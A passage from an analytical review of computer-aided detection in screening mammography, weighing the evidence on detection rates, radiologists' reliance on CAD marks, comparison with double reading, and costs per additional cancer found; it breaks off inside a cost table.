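Detection rises by 10% in the first year, from 100 cancers to 110, and then returns to 100, the number of new cancers each year. Ten women a year are still diagnosed a year sooner than they would have been without CAD, but fewer cancers are left undetected from earlier years, and the two effects cancel out.

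If *m*₀ is the share of new cancers that radiologists miss without CAD and *m*₁ the share they miss with it, the average rise in detection over the first *n* annual rounds is

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / *n*

If the miss rate is 20% without CAD and 10% with it, the measured gain in the detection rate is 10% over one round, 5% over two and 2% over five, so it shrinks the longer researchers follow the practice.

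The detection rate returns exactly to its old level only if every missed cancer is found at the next mammogram. Some cause symptoms first and become interval cancers. If this happened to a fifth of missed cancers, the 20 missed each year before CAD would include four interval cancers and 16 found in the next round, so radiologists would find 96 cancers a year. They would find 106 in the first year with CAD and 98 a year after that. Interval cancers would fall from four a year to two.

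Interval cancers are a better measure than detection because a fall in interval cancers lasts. A lasting rise in detection is harder to interpret, since it could also come from finding DCIS that would never have caused symptoms.

Nishikawa and Levman both point out that tumour size and stage should also improve with CAD, because a cancer found a year earlier has had less time to grow. But if the ten cancers that CAD brings forward each year are 5 mm smaller than they would otherwise have been, the average size of all 100 cancers falls by only 0.5 mm, a difference that even a large cohort study could miss. The 2011 cohort study found no improvement in size or stage with CAD, which is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one.

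### Why sensitivity can mislead

The cohort studies' measure of sensitivity has a related flaw, because it leaves out any missed cancer not diagnosed within the following year.

Levman gives the example of a screening centre that detects 800 cancers a year, while another 200 women receive a diagnosis after a negative mammogram. Its sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The centre then adds CAD, which finds 100 cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until a later round. Sensitivity becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. The centre detects 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by less than two percentage points.

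If those 100 hidden cancers are included, sensitivity before CAD was 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, so the true improvement is nine points.

The arithmetic is right, and it applies to the small rises in sensitivity in the 2007 and 2011 cohorts. Levman also concludes that CAD is helping, partly because the studies most open to this flaw found the least benefit, but that doesn't follow. His example shows that a real gain could be hidden, but a useless aid would have produced the same small differences.

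He recommends looking at the detection rate in the first round with CAD, which should rise by the full amount. The 2007 study approximates that test, because its facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months. If their patients came once a year, about two-thirds of the mammograms with CAD were the woman's first with it, and a 10% first-round gain would have raised overall detection with CAD by nearly 7%. The actual rise was 1.2%, but with only 156 cancers, the uncertainty is about 15% to 20% either way, which is too large to distinguish a 7% rise from no rise.

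Nishikawa concluded that a study of CAD must be at least five times as large as other screening studies, because CAD can help only with the few cancers that radiologists miss.

### Against a second radiologist

Matthew Gromet compared CAD with double reading at Charlotte Radiology in North Carolina, where two radiologists read every screening mammogram until 2003, when the practice switched to a single reader with CAD. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports that the same nine radiologists did the first reading in the double-reading period and the only reading afterwards. They read 112,413 mammograms in the first period and 118,808 in the second. The second figure is nearly four times the number read with CAD in the 2007 cohort study. They were also more experienced with CAD, averaging 13,201 CAD readings each, compared with 821 for the radiologists in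 that study.

The British trial, CADET II, tested the same substitution at three centres in England. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. The table gives the results for the women who had both, next to Gromet's.

| Study | Reading | Recall rate | Cancers detected per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
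|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gromet | First of two readers | 10.2% | 4.12 | 81.4% |
| Gromet | Both readers | 11.9% | 4.46 | 88.0% |
| Gromet | Single reader with CAD | 10.6% | 4.20 | 90.4% |
| CADET II | Two readers | 3.4% | 7.06 | 87.7% |
| CADET II | Single reader with CAD | 3.9% | 7.02 | 87.2% |

In Charlotte, CAD appears to have improved sensitivity by nine percentage points over the first reader, but the detection rate rose by only 2%. Both figures can be right only if fewer women in the CAD period had a known cancer. Dividing the detection rate by sensitivity gives about 5.06 known cancers per 1,000 in the first reader's figures and 4.65 in the CAD period. Missed cancers fell from 0.94 to 0.45 per 1,000.

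If that fall is real, it is the benefit we would expect from the example with interval cancers, and the best evidence for CAD in this section. But women screened later may have had less time to be diagnosed. Azavedo and colleagues could not establish how long Gromet followed the women, and rated the study as low quality.

The first reader is also an imperfect substitute for a radiologist who works alone. She knew that a colleague would read the same films, so she may have been less careful, as may a reader in a sequential study. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) describes CAD as more sensitive than double reading, and its sensitivity was higher in percentage terms. However, the two readers detected more cancers per 1,000, a difference that Azavedo and colleagues list as not significant. The second reader's contribution came with 140 additional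 biopsies.

### What the British trial compared

CADET II is a randomised trial, but its main result comes from 28,723 women whose mammograms went through both double reading and single reading with CAD, rather than from comparing randomly assigned groups. The groups that had only one procedure were far too small for a useful comparison. Only 1,152 women had double reading alone, with 12 cancers detected, and 1,182 had single reading with CAD alone, with eight (AuntMinnie, 2008).

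The smaller groups may have made the readings more realistic. Nishikawa praised Gilbert's team for withholding the CAD output in a small fraction of cases, so that readers knew the result might depend on them alone, which should discourage a careless first reading.

Among the women who had both double reading and single reading with CAD, the readers found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 and single reading with CAD found 198. Both procedures found 170, only double reading found another 29, and only single reading with CAD found the other 28. A programme that replaced its second radiologist with CAD would have missed 29 cancers and found 28 others. Gilbert and colleagues found no significant difference in pathology between the two sets.

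The sensitivities in the table are based only on these 227 cancers, which exclude any that both procedures missed, so both figures are too high, as the researchers acknowledged. Azavedo and colleagues put the uncertainty in the difference between the two sensitivities at about plus or minus seven percentage points. The two procedures performed similarly, but the trial can't rule out a modest advantage for either.

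CAD led to a statistically significant increase of five recalls per 1,000 women. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that programmes using CAD should keep the recall rate low by adding arbitration, in which a further opinion settles disputed recalls.

In an earlier study by the same group, CAD appeared to work better than a second radiologist. Eight radiologists used CAD to re-read more than 10,000 mammograms that had originally been double-read. Health Imaging's *CAD more effective than double reading images* reports that they found "6.5 percent more cancers", or a 15% increase in the detection rate. The two figures agree if the first is in percentage points and double reading had found about 43% of the cancers. CADET II made the same comparison in women attending for screening and found no such advantage.

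CADET II is directly relevant to a European programme that is short of radiologists. It doesn't show whether an American radiologist who works alone should add CAD, because neither procedure was single reading without it. If a second reader adds 5–17% more cancers, as Azavedo and colleagues estimate, one British reader alone would have found between 170 and 190 of the 199, and CAD would have contributed between eight and 28. But if the single readers in the trial could have found 198 without CAD, the result would have been the same and CAD would have contributed nothing.

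British readers also differ from most American ones. All those in the trial had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. They recalled far fewer women, so they may have passed over more borderline findings that a CAD mark could lead them to reconsider. An American radiologist who already recalls one woman in ten has fewer such findings left to reconsider.

### Pooling the results

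Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, combined ten studies of single reading with and without CAD. They also combined 17 studies of double reading. All figures are odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

| Compared with single reading | Cancer detection | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading with CAD | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |
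| Double reading with arbitration | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

Applied to the rates at the seven BCSC facilities before CAD, these intervals would mean eight to eleven more recalls per 1,000 women with CAD, and between 0.2 fewer and 0.5 more cancers detected. In a conference summary, *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (2008), Taylor and Potts saw "strong grounds" for preferring double reading with arbitration, the only option that both raised detection and lowered recalls.

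The interval of 9% to 12% for the increase in recalls with CAD describes the average across these studies. It is a poor guide to what another practice should expect, because the effect varied considerably between studies, as Taylor and Potts warned. Gur found no increase, while Freer and Ulissey found an 18% increase.

Nishikawa argued that the meta-analysis was invalid because it mixed before-and-after studies with sequential ones. In his analysis of seven sequential studies, CAD increased cancers detected by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. AuntMinnie's report also gives an average of 5.3% for sequential studies and doesn't explain the difference. At the seven facilities, increases of 9.3% and 12.4% would mean about 0.4 more cancers and 12 or 13 more recalls per 1,000 women, or roughly 31 false positives for each additional cancer.

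His estimate for detection ranges from 6.3% to 12.9%. Detection can't fall in a sequential study, so no resampling of the data could have produced a loss. This makes it less impressive that the range is well above zero. Excluding before-and-after studies, as he recommends, would remove the dilution of CAD's benefit over time, but it would also remove the studies that could reveal harm.

*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a later scoping review, cites a systematic review in which most studies that added CAD to single reading found higher sensitivity. If many of these favourable studies were sequential, counting them has the same weakness as the sequential design itself.

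The 2012 review by Azavedo and colleagues included only studies that compared CAD with double reading. From 1,049 abstracts, they read 53 articles in full and kept four, but considered only CADET II good enough to grade. They judged the evidence insufficient, partly because it came from one trial with incomplete follow-up and unusually experienced readers. None of the four studies measured survival. The review excluded nine large studies because they compared CAD with single reading, so its conclusion has no bearing on whether CAD helps an American radiologist.

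### How far design explains the conflict

The conflict over detection is smaller than it appears from the headline percentages. Suppose CAD increases the number of cancers found in its first round by 8%, about what Morton and colleagues measured. By Nishikawa's arithmetic, a before-and-after study would find an increase of 4% with two annual rounds of CAD and 2% with four. Gur's 1.7% fits either figure.

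Chance probably explains much of the remaining variation between studies. Freer and Ulissey used the same design as Morton and colleagues but reported more than twice the gain in cancer detection. Gur and Cupples both compared the years before and after CAD was introduced, and Gur found a 1.7% increase while Cupples found 16.1%. The number of additional cancers was small enough to explain both differences.

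If CAD brought detection forward by a year for 8% of cancers, there should have been fewer interval cancers, those found between screening mammograms. Gromet's figures suggest such a fall, but the far larger digital cohort had slightly more interval cancers with CAD than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Study design doesn't explain these interval cancer results. Less careful readings before consulting CAD would explain why sequential studies showed a gain and routine practice did not.

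None of the studies here randomly assigned women to single reading with or without CAD, a design that could settle the question. Gromet told Yee that such a trial would be "ethically difficult" because some women would have single reading without CAD. In 2003, when Gromet's practice adopted the software, US radiologists still read about 73% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms without it.

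## How radiologists responded to the marks

CAD marks most of the visible cancers that radiologists overlook, yet US practices that used it found few extra cancers, if any. There are four main explanations. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss marks, including the correct ones. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that a spot was harmless, and so missed cancers they would have found without CAD. They may have recalled more women both with and without cancer, without getting better at telling the two groups apart. Or the marks may have hardly influenced them.

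### Dismissing correct marks

Khoo and colleagues tested CAD on the mammograms of 6,111 women in the British screening programme. Single readers missed 12 cancers. The software correctly marked nine of these, but the readers overruled seven of the marks. Ridley (2005), in *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection*, reports that CAD raised the sensitivity of single reading by 1.3%, compared with 8.2% for a second reader. If the readers had acted on all nine correct marks instead of two, the gain from CAD would have been roughly 6%.

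These numbers also give an estimate of two out of nine for *a*, the share of marked missed cancers for which a radiologist would order a recall. ImageChecker's label lists earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers, based on the assumption that *a* was 1. If *a* is two-ninths, that maximum falls to 5.2%. Nine cancers are too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 3% to 60%.

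Radiologists acted on correct marks more often in a study where eight of them used CAD to re-read more than 10,000 British mammograms from 1996. In *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005) report that the radiologists acted on 92% of the marked cancers that the original two readers had found. Among marked cancers that were found only later, the radiologists acted on 56% of those diagnosed before the next screening round and 69% of those found in that round. These percentages overstate the response to the marks themselves because they include cancers that the radiologists would have noticed without a mark.

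Experience with the software encourages radiologists to dismiss its marks, because nearly all the feedback they get favours dismissal. If the software makes two false marks per examination, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees about 10,000 false marks and perhaps five marks on cancers she has overlooked. When she acts on a false mark, further tests soon show that she was wrong, but when she dismisses a mark on a cancer, she may hear nothing for a year or more, and a colleague may read the patient's next mammogram.

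Before a radiologist looks again at a marked spot, the odds that it is an overlooked cancer are about 1 to 2,000. Suppose she recalls a woman only if the chance of cancer is at least 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. By Bayes' theorem, to justify a recall, the spot's appearance would have to be about 40 times as common among overlooked cancers as among harmless marked spots (2,000 ÷ 49). Few overlooked cancers are likely to look that distinctive, so even a careful radiologist will dismiss some correct marks.

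Dismissal of the marks can explain why radiologists find so few additional cancers with CAD, but not why recalls rose at many film practices or why some radiologists appear to miss more cancers with CAD than without it.

### Relying on missing marks

An examination without marks is evidence that a woman is healthy. About 20% of healthy women have no marks. If the software marks 85% of cancers, and women with cancer get false marks as often as other women, only 3% of women with cancer have no marks (15% × 20%). The rate of cancer among women without marks would then be about 0.8 per 1,000, compared with 5.16 among all women screened. A radiologist who relaxes when she sees no marks will usually be right, but she is more likely to miss a cancer that the software missed.

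Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested what happens when the software fails. Their 60 cases included 30 with cancer. ImageChecker had correctly marked the cancer in ten of these, marked only the wrong places in 11, and placed no marks in nine. Twenty British film readers, including radiologists and radiographers, read the cases with CAD. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial in which it had missed about 30% of cancers, and the researchers did not tell them that it would now miss two-thirds.

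The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To find out whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers had 19 other readers assess them without CAD, and those readers recalled 68%. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

| Cases | Readers with CAD | Readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
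| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, false marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers without any marks, as expected if readers took the absence of marks as a sign that a mammogram was normal. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, but even without those six, the detection rates were 33% with CAD and 54% without it. Readers with CAD did better, however, on healthy women whose mammograms had no marks, so the same reliance on CAD may have spared some women a needless recall.

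The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the first one's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, and missing marks cannot explain that gap. It was not statistically significant, but these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If so, about nine points of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers could reflect a difference between the groups, leaving 16.

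Ten of the 20 readers with CAD answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial. Five said the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting. At most a quarter of the unmarked cases in each set of the earlier trial had cancer, compared with a third in this test, so the readers' trust in the software was less reasonable here.

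Alberdi and colleagues compare the result to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid too much. In simulated aviation tasks, for example, students failed to respond to problems that the aid had not flagged. A radiologist might similarly stop searching too soon when she sees no marks. She might also notice a suspicious spot but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it.

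A US study avoided differences between groups by testing the same radiologists twice. Stephen Taplin and his colleagues asked 19 radiologists to read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. According to Patient Care Online, 114 of the women developed cancer within a year, 113 developed it in the following year and 114 remained free of cancer for two years. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, the radiologists identified 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it.

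Although this average was flat, radiologists were significantly less likely to judge a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. Taplin said in a statement quoted by HealthDay (2006) that radiologists must still use their own judgement to decide whether the lesions they see need further tests.

The Italian study *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* found an even larger drop. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases without CAD and then, one or two weeks later, with it. For cancers the software did not mark, they reported suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without CAD but only 31 with it, a fall of 60%. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings should produce changes in both directions, so it probably does not explain such a steep fall.

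Ciatto and colleagues left this loss out of their main result. They assumed that CAD could only add recalls, because a radiologist using it as a second reader is not allowed to drop a suspicion. Among 589 readings of mammograms with cancer, they counted 190 detections without CAD and 248 with it. Subtracting the 46 lost suspicions from the 248 leaves 202, which reduces the gain from 58 detections to 12.

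### Who gains and who loses

In the earlier British trial, 50 readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with CAD and once without. CAD did not significantly change their sensitivity or specificity. Taylor, Champness and colleagues, who reported the trial in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005), cautioned that marks might have effects in routine use that an experiment cannot detect.

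Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for opposite effects that might have cancelled out in the trial. They measured the difficulty of each cancer, *d*, as the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader's ability without CAD as

*s* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a reader of ability *s* would recall a cancer of difficulty *d*, with and without CAD. The difference between the two probabilities is the estimated effect of CAD for that combination of ability and difficulty.

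The results suggested dividing the readers into 44 less able and six more able, and the cancers into 45 easier and 15 harder. With CAD, the less able readers' sensitivity for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the more able readers' sensitivity for the harder cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7).

The software also did worse on the harder cancers, correctly marking only 4 of 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. Radiologists gain most from an aid that finds the cancers they miss, but CAD mostly found those they would have seen anyway.

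The loss among the best readers is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. The researchers drew the dividing lines after looking at the results, and the 14.5 points amount to only about 13 decisions. They also chose the six readers for their good results without CAD. Some of these readers were probably lucky in the session without CAD and would have done worse in the session with it even if CAD had no effect.

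Without CAD, these six recalled 40.4% of the harder cancers and the other readers recalled 29.3%. If that entire lead was luck, luck would account for about 11 of the 14.5 points. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explanation because ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated, but the correlation narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.08). They also found no significant effect when they analysed the cancers with and without correct marks separately. If missing marks had misled the best readers, the loss should have been clearest among the cancers without correct marks, although these groups might have been too small to detect it.

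Gilbert and colleagues concluded that CAD's failure to mark some cancers did no harm in their study. Radiologists using CAD found 37 cancers that the original two readers had missed, including 21 that CAD had not marked. The radiologists could therefore still find unmarked cancers, but they did not also read the cases without CAD, so they might have found even more unaided. The 21 cancers do support the researchers' suggestion that looking at a mammogram again can help even without a correct mark.

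### Recalling more women

CAD can also increase the number of cancers found by making radiologists quicker to recall. To distinguish this from a better ability to recognise cancer, researchers can use *d′*, the measure calculated earlier for the seven US facilities. Written with the false positive rate instead of specificity, it is

*d′* = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(false positive rate)

If a radiologist only lowers her decision threshold, sensitivity and false positives both rise and *d′* stays the same.

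In the study by Ciatto and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1% with CAD, and recalls of healthy women from 16.9% to 23.9%. The researchers also simulated double reading by pairing the radiologists' unaided results and counting a case as positive if either reader recalled it. The table compares these figures with those from the seven US facilities in Fenton's 2007 study.

| Readings | Sensitivity | False positive rate | *d′* |
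|---|---|---|---|
| Italian radiologists without CAD | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.50 |
| Italian radiologists with CAD | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.51 |
| Two Italian radiologists without CAD | 46.1% | 26.1% | 0.54 |
| US facilities before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 |
| US facilities with CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 |

In both countries, CAD raised sensitivity and false positives but hardly changed *d′*. The Italian values are much lower because screening had already missed all the cancers in that study, and most had left only faint signs. For the 11 cancers that were clearly visible in retrospect, *d′* rose slightly, from 0.96 to 1.03.

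The additional Italian recalls included more cancers than random selection would have. To raise the false positive rate from 16.9% to 23.9%, the radiologists had to recall 8.4% of the healthy women they had previously passed. Recalling the same share of the missed cancers would have raised sensitivity to only 37.9%, but it rose to 42.1%. However, radiologists who simply lowered their threshold would also do better than chance, because they would recall the most suspicious of the remaining cases.

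Like the earlier calculation, these figures assume that suspicion varies as much among women with cancer as among women without it. It probably varies more among women with cancer, since some cancers are obvious and others are almost invisible. If it varied 25% more, lowering the threshold would by itself have reduced the Italian *d′* by about 0.05, so *d′* could have stayed constant even if radiologists had become slightly better at distinguishing the two groups.

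The US comparison is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in *d′* that extends about 0.27 on either side of the estimate. Accuracy was lower with CAD in Fenton's adjusted model.

The British trial provides more direct evidence that marks make radiologists suspicious. AuntMinnieEurope reported in 2008 that Eugenio Alberdi's team had extracted 5,839 reports on individual spots from the readers' notes on 59 of the 60 cancer cases. Readers were more likely to report a spot, and to consider it suspicious, if it had a mark. Marks in places without cancer made them more likely to recall the woman. The most able readers appeared less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks, which suggests that any harm CAD did to their decisions came from missing marks instead.

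The notes also showed that in 13.5% of recalls the reader had picked out a spot other than the cancer. Most studies count such a recall as a detected cancer, so a false mark can raise measured sensitivity without helping the reader see the cancer.

A lower threshold fits the film studies in which recalls rose, but it fits poorly with the digital cohort and Gur's before-and-after study, where recalls did not rise.

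### Little or no influence

Cole and colleagues tested two commercial systems, made by iCAD and R2, on digital mammograms and found that radiologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the marks. For both systems, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.71 without CAD and 0.72 with it. The changes in this area, sensitivity and specificity were not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that radiologists seldom change their minds after reaching a decision. It is weaker evidence of what happens when they know that CAD will follow, or when they look at the marks before finishing their own search.

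In the British trial, readers judged the cases with and without CAD in separate sessions, and about 28% of their decisions differed between the two. Radiologists often change their decisions on a second reading, and the trial did not include two unaided readings of the same cases, which would have shown how often this happened without CAD. When readers had been unsure about a healthy woman without CAD, their decisions with it tended to move towards no recall, but decisions about women with cancer showed no such shift. Alberdi and colleagues think the absence of marks may have reassured the readers.

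In the timing studies, each extra mark lengthened a reading by several seconds, which also suggests that radiologists do not ignore the marks. Radiologists who rarely change their decisions have therefore probably looked at the marks and rejected them.

### Departures from second-reader use

A radiologist who follows the instructions for second-reader use cannot miss a cancer because CAD failed to mark it. The experiments suggest that readers find these instructions hard to follow. In Alberdi's study, the researchers told readers to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the CAD output, but did not require them to record a decision first.

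Some radiologists also think a mark should do more than draw attention to a spot. AuntMinnieEurope reported that when Alberdi told a conference in 2008 that CAD was not meant to make readers more suspicious of a marked lesion, a radiologist who regularly used it replied, "That is exactly what CAD is for." Radiologists who treat a mark as evidence of cancer may easily treat the lack of one as evidence that there is no cancer.

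A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *M* be the number of overlooked cancers that the software marks and *a* the share of them that the radiologist acts on. Let *U* be the number of cancers she would find unaided but the software leaves unmarked, and *r* the share of those that she drops or overlooks because there is no mark. The change in the number of cancers found is

*aM* − *rU*

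In the study by Morton and colleagues, radiologists found eight more cancers by acting on the software's marks (*aM* = 8). The software failed to mark 27 cancers that radiologists had already found (*U* = 27). If radiologists had dismissed 30% of those 27 because the software had not marked them, CAD would not have increased the total number of cancers detected.

That level of reliance is plausible. Alberdi's readers without CAD recalled 62% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, and those with CAD recalled 47%, excluding six cancers that were probably invisible. This implies an *r* of about 24%, and the Italian figures imply 60%. Both are probably too high for routine screening, because the test cases were difficult and a radiologist is less likely to drop an obvious cancer. But even half of Alberdi's figure would cancel about 40% of the gain that Morton and colleagues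 measured.

Lehman's team found that radiologists who worked both with and without CAD had lower sensitivity with it, which would fit this kind of reliance. But the cohort studies did not record when radiologists switched on the marks or whether they dropped findings afterwards, so they can't show how often this happened.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different changes in recalls.

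| Explanation | Overlooked cancers with a mark | Visible cancers without a mark | Healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of marks | Few more recalls | No change | Little change |
| Reliance on missing marks | No change | Fewer recalls | Fewer recalls when there are no marks |
| Lower threshold | More recalls | No change, or more recalls | More recalls |
| No influence | No change | No change | No change |

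The same radiologist may dismiss most marks, become a little more suspicious of marked spots, and become less suspicious of unmarked areas, all at once. The number of cancers she finds could then stay the same while her recalls go up or down, depending on how many marks the software makes. An unchanged number of detected cancers therefore does not prove that CAD had no influence. The evidence that radiologists dismiss marks and rely somewhat on their absence is stronger than the evidence that CAD has no influence, but the size of each effect in routine practice is unknown.

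An experiment could separate these effects by randomly varying the marks shown on the same mammograms. Some readers would see a cancer with its correct mark, others without a mark, and others with a false mark elsewhere. Comparing their decisions would measure how much readers rely on the absence of a mark, without the differences between groups that weaken Alberdi's study. Varying the number of false marks would test whether radiologists dismiss fewer correct marks when they see fewer false ones.

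The readers would also have to record the location of each finding before and after seeing the marks, so that a recall for the wrong spot would not count as a success. Eye tracking could show whether a reader who missed an unmarked cancer never looked at it or looked and judged it harmless. Researchers would need records of when each radiologist switched on the marks, and which findings they added or dropped afterwards, to find out how often the same things happen in the clinic.

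## What CAD cost per additional cancer found

In the 2007 cohort study, CAD led US radiologists to recall an estimated 157 women and biopsy 15 for each additional cancer detected. Another calculation from the same data gives about 620 recalls, and the sequential study by Morton and colleagues gives 25. The estimates vary so much because the number of additional cancers is close to zero, so a small change in it greatly changes the ratio.

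### An account per 1,000 women

CAD adds a cost for every woman screened, whether or not its marks change the reading. Neff (2011), in *CAD Ineffective, Counterproductive For Breast Cancer Patients*, puts the 2009 software fee at about $12 per screening mammogram, or about $12,000 per 1,000 women, which added 9–15% to the cost of screening. Radiologists also spend about 6.4 hours per 1,000 examinations reviewing the marks. Part of the fee pays for this time, so an insurer that adds the cost of those hours to the fee counts some of it twice.

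The table applies the same fee and reading time to three of the cohort studies and adds the changes each study found in recalls, biopsies and cancers.

| Change per 1,000 women | 2007 cohort | 2011 cohort | 2015 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fee | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Reading time | 6.4 hours more | 6.4 hours more | 6.4 hours more |
| Recalls | 31 more | 5 more | 4 fewer |
| Biopsies | 2.9 more | No figure | No figure |
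| Cancers detected | 0.05 more | 0.4 fewer | 0.04 fewer |
| Recalls per additional cancer | 620 | No additional cancers | No additional cancers |

Health Imaging reported that the fall in detection in the 2011 *JNCI* study was statistically significant and came mostly from invasive cancers. But the adjusted odds ratio of 1.01 from Fenton and colleagues, taken literally, means 0.04 more cancers detected per 1,000 women. With five to eleven additional false positives per 1,000, that would be between 140 and 310 additional false positives for each additional cancer. An odds ratio of 0.99 would have meant no additional cancers.

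In the 2015 study, radiologists using CAD on digital mammograms recalled no more women and found no more cancers than those reading without it, so CAD added only its fee and reading time. The upper limit of the study's confidence interval is a 15% gain in detection, or about 0.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. If the gain were that large, insurers would have paid about $20,000 in CAD fees for each additional cancer found.

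### Why one study gives both 157 and 620

Dividing 31 recalls by 0.05 cancers gives 620, and dividing 2.9 biopsies by 0.05 gives 58. Fenton's team probably reached its much lower figures by treating the rise in sensitivity as real. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, and 5.48 women per 1,000 across all 43 facilities had cancer:

0.036 × 5.48 = 0.197 additional cancers per 1,000 women

31 / 0.197 = 157 recalls per additional cancer

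2.9 / 0.197 = 15 biopsies per additional cancer

Both results match the published figures. Using the cancer rate at the seven CAD facilities before they adopted the software (5.16 per 1,000) would give 167 and 16 instead. CancerNetwork reported the estimate as 156 women called back and 14 unnecessary biopsies, which excludes the woman who has cancer.

Sensitivity is the better measure here because fewer women had cancer in the CAD period, although extra DCIS may account for some of the rise in sensitivity. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of three percentage points to a rise of ten. With a ten-point rise, radiologists would recall about 54 women for each additional cancer found, but with a three-point fall they would find fewer cancers with CAD than without it.

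The figure of 620 is even less stable. Without rounding, it is about 570. Radiologists detected 131 cancers with CAD, and the figure would have been about 360 if they had detected one more and about 1,400 if they had detected one fewer. With two fewer, there would have been no gain, so the figure could not have been calculated. If a single number is needed from the study, 157 is the better choice, but it should always come with the warning that the true gain may be zero.

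Other evidence is much more favorable to CAD. The results from Morton and colleagues amount to 25 recalls and 2.6 biopsies for each additional cancer. The ECRI Institute, which evaluates medical technology, produced the evidence review that put the gain at 50 cancers per 100,000 women. According to the Spokane Journal of Business, the institute also estimated that CAD would lead radiologists to recall between 1,090 and 1,290 women without cancer, 80 of whom would have a biopsy. That is 22 to 26 unnecessary recalls and 1.6 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer.

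ECRI estimates that CAD leads to about 23 needless recalls for each additional cancer it finds, roughly the same ratio as in screening without CAD. The 2007 study's estimate is nearly seven times as high.

### The national bill

Fenton's team estimated in 2007 that using CAD on every US screening mammogram would cost about $550 million a year, including CAD fees and follow-up tests after additional recalls. The recall figures came from the seven facilities, where recalls rose six times as much as in the 2011 study, so the estimate for follow-up tests is probably too high.

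The team also described the $550 million as an 18% increase, which implies that screening cost about $3.1 billion a year without CAD. AuntMinnie's *Study renews call for less frequent breast cancer screening* gives an estimate of $7.8 billion for all US mammography screening in 2010, and $550 million is 7% of that.

The 2015 study's estimate of more than $400 million a year covers only fees. It started from 38.8 million mammograms a year, about 80% of them for screening. If radiologists used CAD on 83% of the screening mammograms, they used it on about 25.8 million examinations a year, at an average fee of $15.50. That average is plausible if roughly a third of the examinations were at Medicare's rate, because Medicare was paying about $7 and many private insurers more than $20.

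Fenton and his colleagues gave a more complete account of CAD's costs, for Medicare alone, in a 2014 research letter. According to The ASCO Post, the costs between 2001 and 2009 were $163 million in fees, $54 million for follow-up tests and procedures, and $62 million for treating additional cases of DCIS, or about $279 million in total. CAD would have cost more than $67 million a year if radiologists had used it on every Medicare screening mammogram.

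The letter attributes 18.2% of diagnostic mammograms, 7.4% of breast biopsies and 11.9% of DCIS diagnoses among Medicare patients in 2009 to CAD. The first two shares follow from the odds ratios in the 2013 Medicare cohort study. If *p* is the share of screening mammograms with CAD and *R* the odds ratio, the share attributable to CAD is

*p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

For diagnostic mammograms, *p* was 0.797 and *R* was 1.28, which gives 0.223 / 1.223, or 18.2%. For biopsies, an odds ratio of 1.10 gives 7.4%. The cost estimate therefore has the same weakness as the cohort study. If the practices that bought CAD would have ordered more tests anyway, the letter's estimate attributes too many tests to the software.

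Doctors treated 4,612 additional Medicare patients for DCIS over the nine years, so the full $279 million comes to about $60,000 per additional patient. Going by the 2013 study, these cases of DCIS were the only additional cancers found with CAD, though CAD may also have led to earlier diagnosis of invasive ones.

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different women and different costs. The last row of the table comes from *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

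| Estimate | Women covered | Costs included | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 cohort study | All US women screened, if all had CAD | Fees and follow-up tests | $550 million |
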